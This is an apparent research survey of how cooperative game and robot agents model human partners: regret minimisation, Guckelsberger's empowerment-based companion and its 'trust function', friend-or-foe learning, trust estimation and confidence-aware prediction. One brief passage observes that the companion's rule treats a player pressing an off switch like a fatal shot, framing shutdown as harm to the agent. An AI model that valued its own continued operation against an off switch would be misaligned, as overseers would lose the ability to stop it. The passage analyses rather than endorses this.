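Every agent scored 0 against the unrestricted adversary, which collected no coins, so that test doesn't distinguish good partners from bad ones. Ordinary adversarial training produced an agent that scored 0 with every partner. Training with rational adversaries made the agent much more reliable than training with copies did, but only the last column shows this. The score-minimising adversary mostly failed to expose the weakness of the agent trained with copies, so doing well against one such adversary is not good evidence that an agent is robust.

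These results come from programs playing with other programs, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their training always produces rational adversaries. The idea also assumes that the human wants what the game's score rewards and only acts in ways that would suit some partner. The model therefore excludes both a malicious person and a tired one who drops the sofa by accident.

Assuming that the human is rational does not protect the agent when the human gains by harming it. Lauffer and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which a player who pushes ahead gains 1 if the other gives way, but both lose 10 if neither does. The rational adversary always pushes ahead, as the unrestricted one does, and the agent learns to give way. Likewise, a player might have a good reason to shoot a companion that was blocking a corridor. The rationality requirement would allow that shot because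 it removes only actions that are bad for the human, but the trust assumption would rule it out because it harms the agent.

### Minimising regret

Another repair keeps all the human's actions but has the agent compare its own actions by *regret*, the difference between an action's result and the best result the agent could have had given the same human behaviour. If the person drops the sofa, both doors give −1, so the regret is 0 either way and sabotage no longer affects the choice.

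Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian (2022), in *Let's Collaborate*, applied this to a robot arm that builds an arch out of blocks. The arm can build it near a person, who may help or interfere, or on the far side of the table, out of the person's reach. In their example, the numbers are units of energy, so lower is better:

| Where the robot builds | Cost if the person doesn't interfere | Cost if the person interferes | Worst cost | Worst regret |
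|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the person | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Away from the person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

A robot that minimises its worst-case cost builds away from the person, while one that minimises its worst-case regret builds nearby, because building away from a cooperative person would produce more regret than building near a hostile one.

Minimising the worst regret involves less trust in the person than it may appear to. In a choice between a safe option with a fixed result and a risky one, it gives equal weight to the risky option's best and worst results, so it favours cooperation only when cooperation offers a large gain. Near the person, the average of 1 and 7 is 4, which is better than the certain cost of 5. In the companion example, the best and worst results of staying average only 1.16 bits, so the companion would leave. The uniform-random model valued staying at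 1.86 bits, so the regret rule is the more cautious of the two here.

Muvvala and colleagues also require the robot to complete the task within an energy budget whatever the person does, and the robot minimises regret only among the strategies that meet this condition. In the example, the robot can try building near the person if its budget is 7 but not if it is 6, because interference might raise its energy use to 7.

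In one demonstration on a real robot arm, the arm began building an arch near a person, who took away one of the supports. The arm then moved to the far side and finished there, using 6 units of energy. A robot that had planned for the worst case would have used 4. In another run, the arm had to line up three blocks. The person interfered at first, and the arm moved away. When a later move by the person made it easier to finish near them, the arm went back and did so. These runs show what the strategy does, but not how often it saves energy with ordinary people.

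To respond this way, the robot must remember what the person has done, so the strategy takes a lot of time and memory to compute. For the arch, raising the budget from 10 to 18 increased computing time from 405 to 898 seconds and memory from about 6 to 22 gigabytes. *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023) attributes major computational problems to this record-keeping.

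Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared regret with maximin by training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. They first used three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent trained for the worst case mostly defected. It was guaranteed at least 3 points over the three rounds, but its worst regret was 9, which is what two constant defectors lose compared with two constant cooperators. The agent trained to minimise regret could score as little as 2.26, but its worst regret was only 3.79. The maximin agent had also trained against a pure defector, so it never learned how to respond when a partner cooperated.

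In a cooking game like *Overcooked*, with partners the agents had not met before, maximin did better:

| What the agent was trained for | Average score | Score with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| The worst mix of partners | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| The lowest worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| An equal mix of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 |

The maximin rule worked here because Villin and colleagues had excluded saboteurs by assumption. They required that the agent's behaviour affect the score with every partner, and the partners had all learned to cook. The worst of them is a clumsy or selfish cook, not someone who constantly blocks the plates.

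Some of the advantage probably comes from easier learning rather than a better way of handling uncertainty. The maximin agent beat the agent trained on an equal mix of partners, 266.9 to 209.7, even when the test used that same mix. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners works like a curriculum. They also suspect that the regret method's results suffered because they could only estimate the best possible score with each partner.

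More recent planning methods let the robot benefit from a helpful person without calculating regret. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) looks for *admissible* strategies. A strategy is admissible if no other does at least as well against every human behaviour and better against some. Admissible strategies always exist and require no assumption about the person's goals or rationality, but they can be too optimistic. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* combines a strategy computed in advance with adjustments made while the robot is running. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), the robot adapts to the person and offers guidance only when it has to, though the guidance helps only if the person follows it.

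Muvvala and Lahijanian rank the robot's aims in order. If the robot can guarantee the task, it does so and looks for help along the way. If it can't, it avoids any state that would make the task impossible. If it can't guarantee that either, it acts "hopefully", planning for the worst human strategy that doesn't force the task to fail.

In Muvvala and Lahijanian's example, a robot has to dry and arrange some objects, and a person could move one of them permanently out of its reach. The robot goes for that object first, assuming the person won't take it away. Once the robot is holding the object, it no longer needs this assumption, because it can keep the task possible from then on. Muvvala and Lahijanian acknowledge that a robot that has to stay hopeful may behave too optimistically. Their assumption is close to the trust assumption, except that it protects the task rather than the robot's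 ability to act.

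## Trusting the human not to disable the agent

Guckelsberger and colleagues deleted from their 2016 companion's forecast any player action that was likely to kill the companion, so that it would be less inclined to flee. But the companion also scored its own actions by how much they would help the player, which gave it a reason to stay close even without the deletion.

### Coupled empowerment maximisation

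The companion had three duties: to keep the player alive, to stay where it could help, and to keep itself alive so that it could go on helping. Each duty became one term of a rule called *coupled empowerment maximisation*:

score of a = α_P × E[Emp_P] + α_T × E[Emp_T] + α_C × E[Emp_C]

The companion takes the action a with the highest score. E[…] is the average value that the companion forecasts after taking a. Emp_P is the player's empowerment, Emp_C is the companion's own, and Emp_T is the *transfer empowerment* from the companion to the player. The researchers settled by experiment on weights of 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion, in the same order as the duties. The lookahead was 2.

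Transfer empowerment has the same formula as ordinary empowerment, but it links one character's actions to another character's sensor:

Emp_T = max over p(a) of I(S_player; A_companion | r)

This quantity is high where the companion could do many different things that the player would notice, and zero where nothing the companion does can affect the player. It therefore rewards the companion for being in a position to help, even from a distance. For example, a companion could score well in a control room from which it can open doors. Salge and Polani use the quantity in the opposite direction, from the human's actions to the robot's sensor, so that the robot stays where the human can affect it.

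As with the hostile character of 2018, the program computes the player's empowerment just before the player's next move and the other two terms just after it. Changing the forecast of that move can therefore affect those two terms, which carry half of the total weight, but not the player's empowerment.

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had proposed the rule earlier in 2016, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, for programs that make art or music with people. In that version, each partner's empowerment could have a plus or a minus sign, so the same rule could support a partner or hold one back. For example, a drawing program might challenge a human artist by leaving only thick brushes in the toolbox. The version had no transfer term and no explicit model of the human. The algorithm added up the results of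 all the partner's possible actions, which, apart from the scale, is the same as treating those actions as equally likely.

### The dungeon tests

The researchers tested the companion in a series of small dungeon scenes and changed the program when a scene exposed a problem. The enemies were predictable and always chased or shot at the nearest character that wasn't an enemy. The companion could sense its own position, direction and health, and any characters within two cells, but not those characters' health.

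In the first scene, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion was facing the enemy. As long as the player's empowerment had some weight, the companion killed the enemy, whatever the other two weights were. It would do this even if the enemy did not threaten the companion. A map of the player's empowerment showed high values where the companion could step in front of the bullet, and lower values where the companion would be facing the player, because the program did not rule out that the companion would shoot its own ally.

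The second scene had two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. The companion's own empowerment was low in the corridor, because it could not move north or south there and many of its two-step action sequences ended in the same place. A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the first room. The companion followed the player through the corridor when the transfer weight was at least 0.3.

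The third scene tested whether the companion would get in the way. Standing directly in front of, behind or beside the player blocked a path and reduced the player's empowerment, so the companion preferred the diagonal squares, where it could still affect the player. In the same scene, the companion's own empowerment dropped when it was in the player's line of fire, so the researchers added the trust function.

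In the last scene, one enemy threatened the companion and another the player. When the player had health to spare, the companion first escaped its own enemy and let the player take a hit. It then killed the player's enemy, and eventually its own. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. The trust function was active in this scene, but the danger came from the enemies.

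### What the trust function deletes

The trust function checks each player action a. It deletes the action from the forecast if all three of these conditions hold:

p(s′ | s, a) > τ  and  Emp_C(s) > 0  and  Emp_C(s′) = 0

Here s is the state just before the player moves, s′ is a state that could follow, and τ is a threshold above zero that the designer sets. The rule removes an action if it is likely enough to reduce the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero. The remaining actions are still equally likely. In the dungeon, removing the shot raises the probability of each of the player's other five actions from 1/6 to 1/5.

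Emp_C(s) has to be above zero because enemies can kill the companion too. If an enemy has killed it before the player moves, the companion has zero empowerment after every player action, and without this condition the program would treat each of those actions as the cause.

The threshold keeps actions that are only slightly dangerous to the companion and might be very useful to the player, such as firing at an enemy with a small chance of hitting the companion. The formula tests one resulting state at a time, so a designer would need to add up the probabilities of all the states in which the companion dies. Otherwise, with τ at 10%, an action with two fatal outcomes, each with a probability of 8%, would stay in the forecast despite a 16% chance of killing the companion.

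The rule covers very little, since it does not delete actions that block the companion, trap it in a corner or wound it. It also applies regardless of the player's reasons, so it would delete pressing an off switch as well as firing a gun.

With a lookahead of 2, the player also moves during the steps over which the program computes the companion's empowerment. The rule has no effect on those moves, so the program still counts a shot as possible there, even if it has just deleted the same shot from the player's next move.

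A hypothetical companion with four health points shows how narrow the rule is. Suppose it has five possible actions, one of which is to idle, and each shot costs one health point. The researchers had already made actions fail more often as health dropped, so at three health points out of four an action works 75% of the time and otherwise has the same effect as idling. With a lookahead of 1, this gives:

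| Health points | Companion's empowerment | Loss from the next shot | Does the trust function delete the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.32 bits | 0.79 bits | No |
| 3 | 1.53 bits | 0.53 bits | No |
| 2 | 1.00 bit | 0.50 bits | No |
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits | Yes |

The forecast keeps the shot from which the companion loses most and drops one of the two from which it loses least. A companion with two or more health points therefore has some reason to avoid the player's line of fire, but a companion that one shot would kill has none. Nobody has reported this behaviour, but it follows from the rule, and the paper notes that the function applies only when a character is close to death.

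The direct evidence for the trust function is a pair of maps of the companion's own empowerment at positions around the player, along with a posted video. Empowerment between the two characters was low without the function, but adding it raised the companion's expected empowerment in the player's shooting range, so the companion was more likely to stay there. The researchers did not count how often the companion fled with and without the function, and they left tests of player enjoyment to future work. Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), describes the studies of the companion and its hostile counterpart as qualitative and observational. *A quantitative study of interactions* later measured the effect of such companions over thousands of games, and supportive behaviour did not emerge.

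### Is trust strictly necessary?

Guckelsberger and colleagues regarded the link between health and performance as optional, but they called coordinating the companion's forecast with the player "strictly necessary" for supportive behaviour. They saw trust as a minimal way of achieving this coordination.

Their own tests are evidence against this. The companion had no trust function in the first two scenes, yet it saved the player from an enemy and followed the player down a corridor. The map that showed the player as a threat plotted only the companion's own empowerment, which has a fifth of the total weight.

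The worked example from the first section can be extended to include the other terms. There, the companion had 2.32 bits of empowerment beside the player and 2 bits out of range, and it left if it thought all five player actions were equally likely. Now suppose it also has 1 bit of transfer empowerment beside the player and none elsewhere. The player's own empowerment is the same either way, so it can be left out. A dead companion has no transfer empowerment, so the risk of a shot reduces both of the remaining terms. With the 2016 weights, the scores are:

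| Human model | Own empowerment × 0.2 | Transfer × 0.3 | Score for staying | Score for leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Leave |
| Uniform-random | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.40 | Stay |
| Trust | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.40 | Stay |

The companion now stays even under the uniform-random model. Staying is the better choice as long as

(1 − q) × (0.2 × 2.32 + 0.3 × 1) > 0.2 × 2

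where q is the probability of a shot. This holds for any q below about 0.48, while the limit was 0.14 when the companion considered only itself. A player would have to be about as likely to shoot the companion as not before it left.

Only large changes to the numbers would change the result. With the same weights, the uniform-random companion would leave only if its transfer empowerment beside the player were below about 0.12 bits. If transfer empowerment stays at 1 bit, the transfer weight would have to fall from the 150% of the weight on the companion's own empowerment used in 2016 to below about 18%.

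The companion has even more reason to stay if the player is in danger. Suppose the player will have 2 bits of empowerment if the companion stays and fights, and will die if it leaves. Staying then gains another 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The program computes the player's empowerment before it accounts for the player's next move, so the companion gets this point whatever it expects the player to do, and would stay and save the player even if it were certain that the player would then shoot it.

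Trust can still affect where the companion stands. A shot travels in the direction the player is facing, so a companion on a diagonal square is safe for the moment. If it has 2.32 bits of its own empowerment and 1 bit of transfer empowerment there, the diagonal square scores 0.76 under the uniform-random model, compared with 0.61 in the line of fire. A companion using that model would stay close but step out of the way, which is often what a player wants. A trusting companion would score both squares at 0.76. The choice of model matters most in a corridor, which has no diagonal squares, or when the best way to help is to walk in front of the player's gun.

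The researchers acknowledged that the weights may need to change in other games. A game that put more weight on the companion's own survival could bring back the problem. But one alternative they suggested would make trust less important. The companion would choose actions mainly for the player's empowerment, then for transfer empowerment, and only then for its own. If this ranking is strict, the companion in the example stays whenever the probability of a shot is below 1, because some chance of influencing the player is better than none.

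Calling the trust function "strictly necessary" is therefore too strong. It corrects an error in one part of the score, but the other parts can be enough to keep the companion at the player's side.

### A graded version

The researchers also wanted a finer rule that would take account of good effects as well as bad ones. They proposed making the probability of each player action proportional to the change in empowerment that it causes:

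p(a) ∝ ΔE

Actions that healed the companion would become more likely in the forecast, and actions that wounded it would become less likely. Every wound would then count to some extent, which would remove the sudden change at the last health point.

The formula needs a transformation before a program can use it, because changes in empowerment, unlike probabilities, can be negative. In the companion example, four of the player's actions leave the companion's empowerment unchanged, and the shot changes it by −2.32 bits. Without a transformation, dividing each change by the total of −2.32, so that the results sum to 1, would give the harmless actions a probability of 0 and the shot a probability of 1. This is the worst-case model, although the formula was intended to express trust.

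One fix is to subtract the lowest value from every value. The harmless actions then have a weight of 2.32 each and the shot has 0, which gives the same forecast as the trust function. But this method always rules out the worst action, even if that action takes only a fraction of a bit from the companion. It also gives no probabilities when every action has the same effect.

An exponential avoids both problems:

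p(a) ∝ exp(β × ΔE)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann model of human choice, but it uses the effect on the companion's empowerment instead of the value to the human. When β is 1, the probability of the shot is 2.4%. In the basic example, where the companion considers only itself, it stays beside the player if β is above about 0.19. Unlike the trust function, this forecast would also allow a companion that kept records to learn that a particular player shoots allies.

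The designer still has to choose β and decide whose empowerment ΔE refers to. The proposal mentions effects on both the player and the companion. If ΔE included the player's empowerment, the forecast would be based partly on people looking after themselves, which is more plausible for strangers than looking after the companion.

A designer could also choose the sign of β to suit the character. In their 2018 work on hostile characters, Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested biasing a character's forecast so that the player appears as an "anticipated threat or harmless peer". A negative β makes the player appear as a threat by making harmful actions more likely in the forecast. With a positive β, the companion expects the player to help it, which makes the player seem friendlier than a harmless peer.

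### Weaker and stronger assumptions

As β grows, the exponential model puts more probability on the human action that is best for the agent. In the limit, the human always chooses that action. In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) built a learning method around this assumption, which he called "friend", and its opposite, which he called "foe".

The method learns a number Q(s, a, h) for each state s and each pair of actions, a for the agent and h for the other player. Q estimates the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. After each move, the program adjusts Q towards the reward it has just received plus the value V of the state it has reached. V depends on whether the designer has labelled the other player a friend or a foe:

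friend: V(s) = max over a and h of Q(s, a, h)

foe: V(s) = max over π of [ min over h of Σ π(a) × Q(s, a, h) ]

In the first line, the agent chooses both its own action and the other player's. In the second line, the other player is a foe who does whatever is worst for the agent, as in the worst-case model, though the agent can protect itself by choosing at random. The sum runs over the agent's actions, and π is a set of probabilities for choosing among them.

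A friend is a much stronger assumption than a player who merely won't kill the companion. To see the difference, suppose that one of the player's five actions is to hand the companion a key, which would raise its empowerment from 2.32 to 3 bits. Three actions change nothing, and the fifth is a fatal shot. By leaving, the companion can have 2.58 bits. If it considers only its own empowerment, the value of staying is:

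| Human model | Value of staying |
|---|---|
| Worst-case, or foe | 0 bits |
| Uniform-random | 1.99 bits |
| Trust function | 2.49 bits |
| Graded, with β = 1 | 2.54 bits |
| Friend | 3 bits |

Only the companion that assumes the player is cooperative stays, because it expects the player to hand over the key. With the trust function, the companion expects no harm from the player, but it also doesn't expect the player to hand over the key rather than wander off.

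A robot that treats the other player as a friend can go wrong even when that player means well. In the earlier sofa example, such a robot values each door at 1 because it assumes the person will match its choice. The person may also want to cooperate but still head for the other door.

The method requires each other player to be labelled a friend or a foe, but a person who shares a room with a robot may be neither. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, tested the friend version in games where the players' interests coincided and the foe version in games where one player's gain was the other's loss. They ran the experiments because proofs that such algorithms eventually settle on an answer give little idea of how they perform in practice.

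In the early 1980s, most researchers working on groups of artificial agents already assumed that the agents had the same goals, or at least goals that did not conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the *benevolent agent assumption* in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985). Agents under this assumption share information and carry out whatever tasks others request. Rosenschein later wrote in *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University* that the term referred to earlier systems whose parts were assumed to have a common interest.

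Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that the assumption leaves out most interactions between agents. Two automated secretaries arranging a meeting each represent a different owner. Military vehicles from allied armies may have different goals, and even enemies may both gain from temporarily avoiding a fight. Robots building a space station share a goal, but they can still get in each other's way when fuel runs low or parts drift off.

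The benevolent agent assumption is about goals, while the trust function is about one kind of action. An agent with the same goals as the companion might still kill it. If the player and the companion both want the player to reach the exit, and the companion is stuck in the only corridor, shooting it may serve their common goal. The 2016 companion was willing to die for the player. Conversely, a player with quite different goals may have no reason to shoot. Salge and Polani describe the trust assumption as treating the player as "benevolent", but the rule requires much less than that word suggests.

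Rosenschein and Genesereth replaced the assumption of benevolence with weaker ones, and worked out what an agent could conclude from each. The weakest is that the others may do anything, at random or out of malice. Even then, an agent can sometimes tell which action to take. In one example, it gets 0 or 1 from its first action and 2 or 3 from its second, depending on what the other agent does. It should take the second, because the worst result from that action is better than the best result from the first. The next assumption is that the other agent's choice doesn't depend on the agent's own. The agent can then compare its actions separately for each choice the other might make, and take an action that is better in every case.

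Neither test helps the companion in the basic example, where staying is better if the player doesn't shoot and worse if the player does. The companion needs to predict whether the player will shoot.

Rosenschein and Genesereth also let agents make binding promises. Each agent lists the combinations of actions it would accept, and if the lists overlap, both must carry out one of the shared combinations. If a player accepted only combinations without a shot and reached a deal with the companion, the companion would have the same forecast as the trust function gives it. The dungeon game had no way to make such a deal, so the companion had to rely on its designers' assumption.

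## Estimating what the human will do

A companion that records what the player does needs fewer assumptions about the player. In the basic example, the companion does better to stay beside a player who shoots with a probability below 0.14 and to leave any other player, so any fixed assumption is wrong for some players. If half of all players never shoot and the other half shoot every second round, a companion that trusts everyone averages 1.74 bits a round, one that avoids everyone gets 2, and one that can tell the players apart averages 2.16.

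Salge and Polani reached a similar view after discussing the 2016 companion. They wrote that an agent can judge whether to avoid a human only if it has a better way to acquire its model of that human.

### One number for the player's attitude

The graded trust rule, p(h) ∝ exp(k × ΔE), gives a single family of forecasts that includes the fixed models. The letter k replaces the earlier β, which has other meanings in the formulas below. When k is zero, every action is equally likely. A large positive k makes the shot almost impossible, as the trust function does, and a large negative k makes it almost certain, as in the worst-case model. In the basic example, the family gives:

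| k | Probability of a shot | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.65 bits | 2 bits | Leave |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.86 bits | 2 bits | Leave |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.27 bits | 2 bits | Stay |

This family is an illustration, not a tested theory of players, most of whom are probably thinking about the exit rather than the companion's empowerment. It is useful because it reduces the choice between the models to estimating one unknown number from the player's behaviour.

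Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, worked out a close relative of this rule:

P(z) = Q(z) × exp(β × U(z)) / N

Q(z) is how often the other player would choose action z if it ignored the agent, U(z) is the agent's average payoff when the other player chooses z, and N makes the probabilities sum to 1. β is positive for a friend and negative for an adversary. U(z) averages over the agent's own strategy, so the other player can respond to the agent's habits, which it may have learned from experience or by spying.

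They illustrated this with two-armed slot machines. In each round, the machine secretly puts a reward behind one arm, and the agent pulls an arm. By their formula, an agent that pulls one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times wins about 72% of the rounds against a friendly machine (β = 1), 50% against an indifferent one and 28% against an adversarial one (β = −1). An agent that flips a coin before each pull wins half of the rounds against each machine. The adversarial machine cannot reduce this agent's winnings, but the agent cannot tell from them which machine it is playing.

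Assuming that the other party is friendly can also lead an agent to prefer riskier options. In another of Ortega and Legg's experiments, the arm with the highest average payoff was also the most predictable. As the machine became friendlier, the agent's best choice moved to arms with lower average but more variable payoffs, because a friendly machine could improve those payoffs more easily. Similarly, if some of the player's actions could help the companion, a high k might lead the companion to places where the player has a lot of control over what happens to it.

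Ortega and Legg suggested estimating β from past rounds, though this requires extra assumptions, such as that the other player's attitude stays the same. A test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) poses the same problem. A friend places the rewards in one of its three rooms, a foe in another and chance in the third, and the agent has to work out which it is dealing with and adapt.

### Learning from harmless rounds

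The simplest way to estimate the probability of a shot is to count. Suppose the companion starts as if it had already seen five rounds, one of which included a shot. Its first estimate is 1/5, the same as under the uniform-random model. The estimate falls to 1/6 after one harmless round beside the player, 1/7 (0.143) after two, and 1/8 (0.125) after three. The third round takes it below the break-even probability of 0.14, so the companion now prefers to stay.

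If the player then shot it and the game revived it, the estimate would rise to 2/9. It would take six more harmless rounds to bring the estimate below break-even again.

The number of imagined rounds determines how quickly the companion changes its mind. If it started with ten imagined shots in fifty rounds, its first estimate would still be 1/5, but it would need 23 harmless rounds instead of three. The strict forms of the trust function and the worst-case model cannot serve as starting points, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

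Estimation has the same drawback as the uniform-random model, because caution keeps the companion away from the evidence. The companion leaves at its first estimate of 1/5, so it never sees a harmless round at close range and the estimate stays at 1/5.

Looking further ahead doesn't help if death is permanent. Suppose a single round beside the player would settle the question forever. The companion would still estimate a 20% chance of losing everything and an 80% chance of getting 2.32 bits a round from then on. The average is 1.86 bits a round, less than the 2 bits it gets by leaving. If the game revives a dead companion in the next round, the companion gives up much less by testing the player. By its own estimates, it gets about 0.22 bits less in total over the three harmless rounds than it would by leaving, and another four harmless rounds make up the difference.

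The companion therefore needs some trust at the start to learn that trust is justified. A designer could begin with one imagined shot in eight rounds, so that the companion stays at first but leaves if the player shoots it and it survives. Evidence can then overturn the initial trust, which seems better than the permanent rule of 2016. The other terms in the 2016 score can also keep the companion beside the player at first, where it can collect evidence. With those terms included, it stayed as long as the probability of a shot was below about 0.48.

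A third way is to learn from smaller harms, where the one-parameter family has an advantage over counting shots. Suppose the companion considers k = −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, which puts the probability of a shot at 0.31. It waits out of range, where one of the player's five actions would block a doorway, a loss of 1 bit for the companion. If the player leaves the doorway clear for five rounds, a high k becomes more plausible, and the estimated probability of a shot falls to 0.13. Without risking its life, the companion has learned enough to approach. But this works only if the same k governs blocking and shooting, and a player may leave a doorway clear because they are busy elsewhere.

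All these estimates also assume that the player will keep behaving as before, but a player who wants to exploit a trusting companion may change their behavior.

### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

A person may also do something that a robot's detailed forecast didn't allow for. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. The quadcopter uses the Boltzmann model and expects the person to take a short route to a known goal. The value of each step is minus the total distance the person would walk if they took that step and then went straight to the goal. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model, rather than as the usual measure of how rational the person is, because a person who seems irrational may just be walking around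 a coffee spill that the robot can't see. After each step, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about roughly ten possible values of β.

An unexpected action can change these beliefs quickly. Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and the person can step one metre towards it, away from it, or to the left or right. With β at 10, a step to the left has a probability of about 1 in 59,000. With β at 0.05, the probability is about 1 in 4. If the robot considers only these two values and assigns a 99% probability to the higher one, a single step to the left lowers that probability to less than 1%. The robot's forecast then spreads out in every direction, close to the uniform-random model, and the robot gives the person more room. Older observations gradually lose weight, so the forecast can narrow again once the person heads for the goal again.

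To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with two robots whose confidence was fixed, one high (β = 10) and one low (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the robot's model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

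These results favour adjusting the forecast over fixing it at either extreme, but the comparison is weak because a fixed value between the two might have done better. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the quadcopter. The model likewise assumed that people would not react, so the robot's plans did not rely on anyone stepping aside.

A confidence-aware robot becomes more cautious after any surprise, including a pleasant one. If a player unexpectedly healed a confidence-aware companion, the companion's forecast would move towards the uniform-random model, raising the predicted probability that the player will shoot it. Estimating k would have the opposite effect, because k measures whether the player's actions help or harm the companion.

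In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), full confidence leaves the robot's original forecast unchanged. The designer sets the lowest confidence level based on how much variation in human behaviour the robot should guard against.

A newer approach does without a theory of why people walk as they do, and measures how wrong the robot's recent forecasts have been. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, used it for robots that move through crowds. The robot forecasts each pedestrian's path, waits to see where they go, and adjusts a safety margin. Leaving out a term that corrects for accumulated errors, the rule is:

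new margin = old margin + η × (miss − δ)

"Miss" is 1 if the forecast error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, δ is the miss rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If δ is 0.1, each miss widens the margin nine times as much as each success narrows it, so the margin settles where about one forecast in ten misses.

The robot first plans an efficient path and then checks it against the margins. If the path fails, the robot checks some alternatives, such as slowing down or holding still, and brakes if none of them passes. Braking can also fail the check, since a stopped robot is not always safe, and the program records these cases. In simulations and on a four-legged robot, Guo and colleagues found that this method balanced safety and speed better than the methods they compared it to. Their guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to people over a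 long run, after allowing for undetected pedestrians and moments when no action passed the check, but it does not cover any single encounter.

Past errors can also be a poor guide once the robot changes its behaviour, because people react to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. For example, a car may collect data on how pedestrians cross in front of it when it drives slowly, then drive faster based on that data. But pedestrians may cross differently in front of a faster car.

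Their solution is to change the plan gradually:

1. Start with a margin wide enough to be safe, such as 2 metres around the pedestrian's predicted path.
2. Drive with that margin several times and record how far pedestrians stray from the prediction.
3. Calculate the margin that those recordings support.
4. Add an allowance for how much pedestrians might change their behaviour in response to the next plan.
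5. Update the plan and repeat.

The allowance is proportional to the change in the plan. To calculate it, the designer must know a limit on how strongly people react to the car, which may be hard to establish for real pedestrians.

The car seems to avoid the companion's problem by starting at a distance and coming closer as the evidence allows. This works for the car because a pedestrian's path is visible from 2 metres away. A companion learns much less by keeping its distance, because from out of range it can't see whether the player would shoot it at close range.

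### Good intentions and competence

An agent can also learn about people from other people's games before it meets its partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked that many later studies have used. Each onion soup earns the two cooks a shared 20 points.

The usual way to train an agent at the time was self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself and so learns to expect a partner that plays as it does. Carroll and colleagues explain why this is a greater problem in cooperation than in competition. In a competitive example, an opponent's mistake gives the agent 7 points when it expected 3. In a cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

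The partner in the second example has exactly the same goals as the agent and still ruins the plan. If the agent could have taken a guaranteed 5 points instead, relying on the partner would be better only if the partner made the right move more than 4/7 of the time. The agent can't determine whether the partner is that reliable just from knowing that the partner means well.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook with the imitator. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: that agent, one trained by self-play, or one trained with a population of other agents.

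The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The overall effect of agent type was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and so was this agent's advantage over each of the others. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the agents that had never seen human play usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction. They kept bumping into their human partner until the human gave way, while the agent trained with the imitation could lead or follow.

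The advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated human, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits. The study is still good evidence that a rough model of human play can be more useful than assuming the partner will play as the agent does. But a bad model can hurt performance. A planning program got stuck in loops when it relied on an imitation trained on one half of the recordings and was tested with an imitation trained on the other half. The same kind of planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner.

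Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation, that practising with an erratic imitation of a human prepares an agent for more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many different kitchens. Jha and colleagues later found that it did. Much of the recent work trains agents without human data, using a wide variety of simulated partners or kitchens.

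*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates this variety by penalising simulated partners for entering certain situations. The partners still have to finish the task, so they find detours, and the main agent learns to work with all of these partners. The program gradually stops penalising essential steps, such as picking up a plate, because practising with a partner that can't do them isn't very useful.

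In one test by Kang and colleagues, four agents had to go to four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from separate training runs. Agents trained with Kang and colleagues' method scored 982 with copies and 957 with agents from separate runs, where the best of the other methods tested scored 236.

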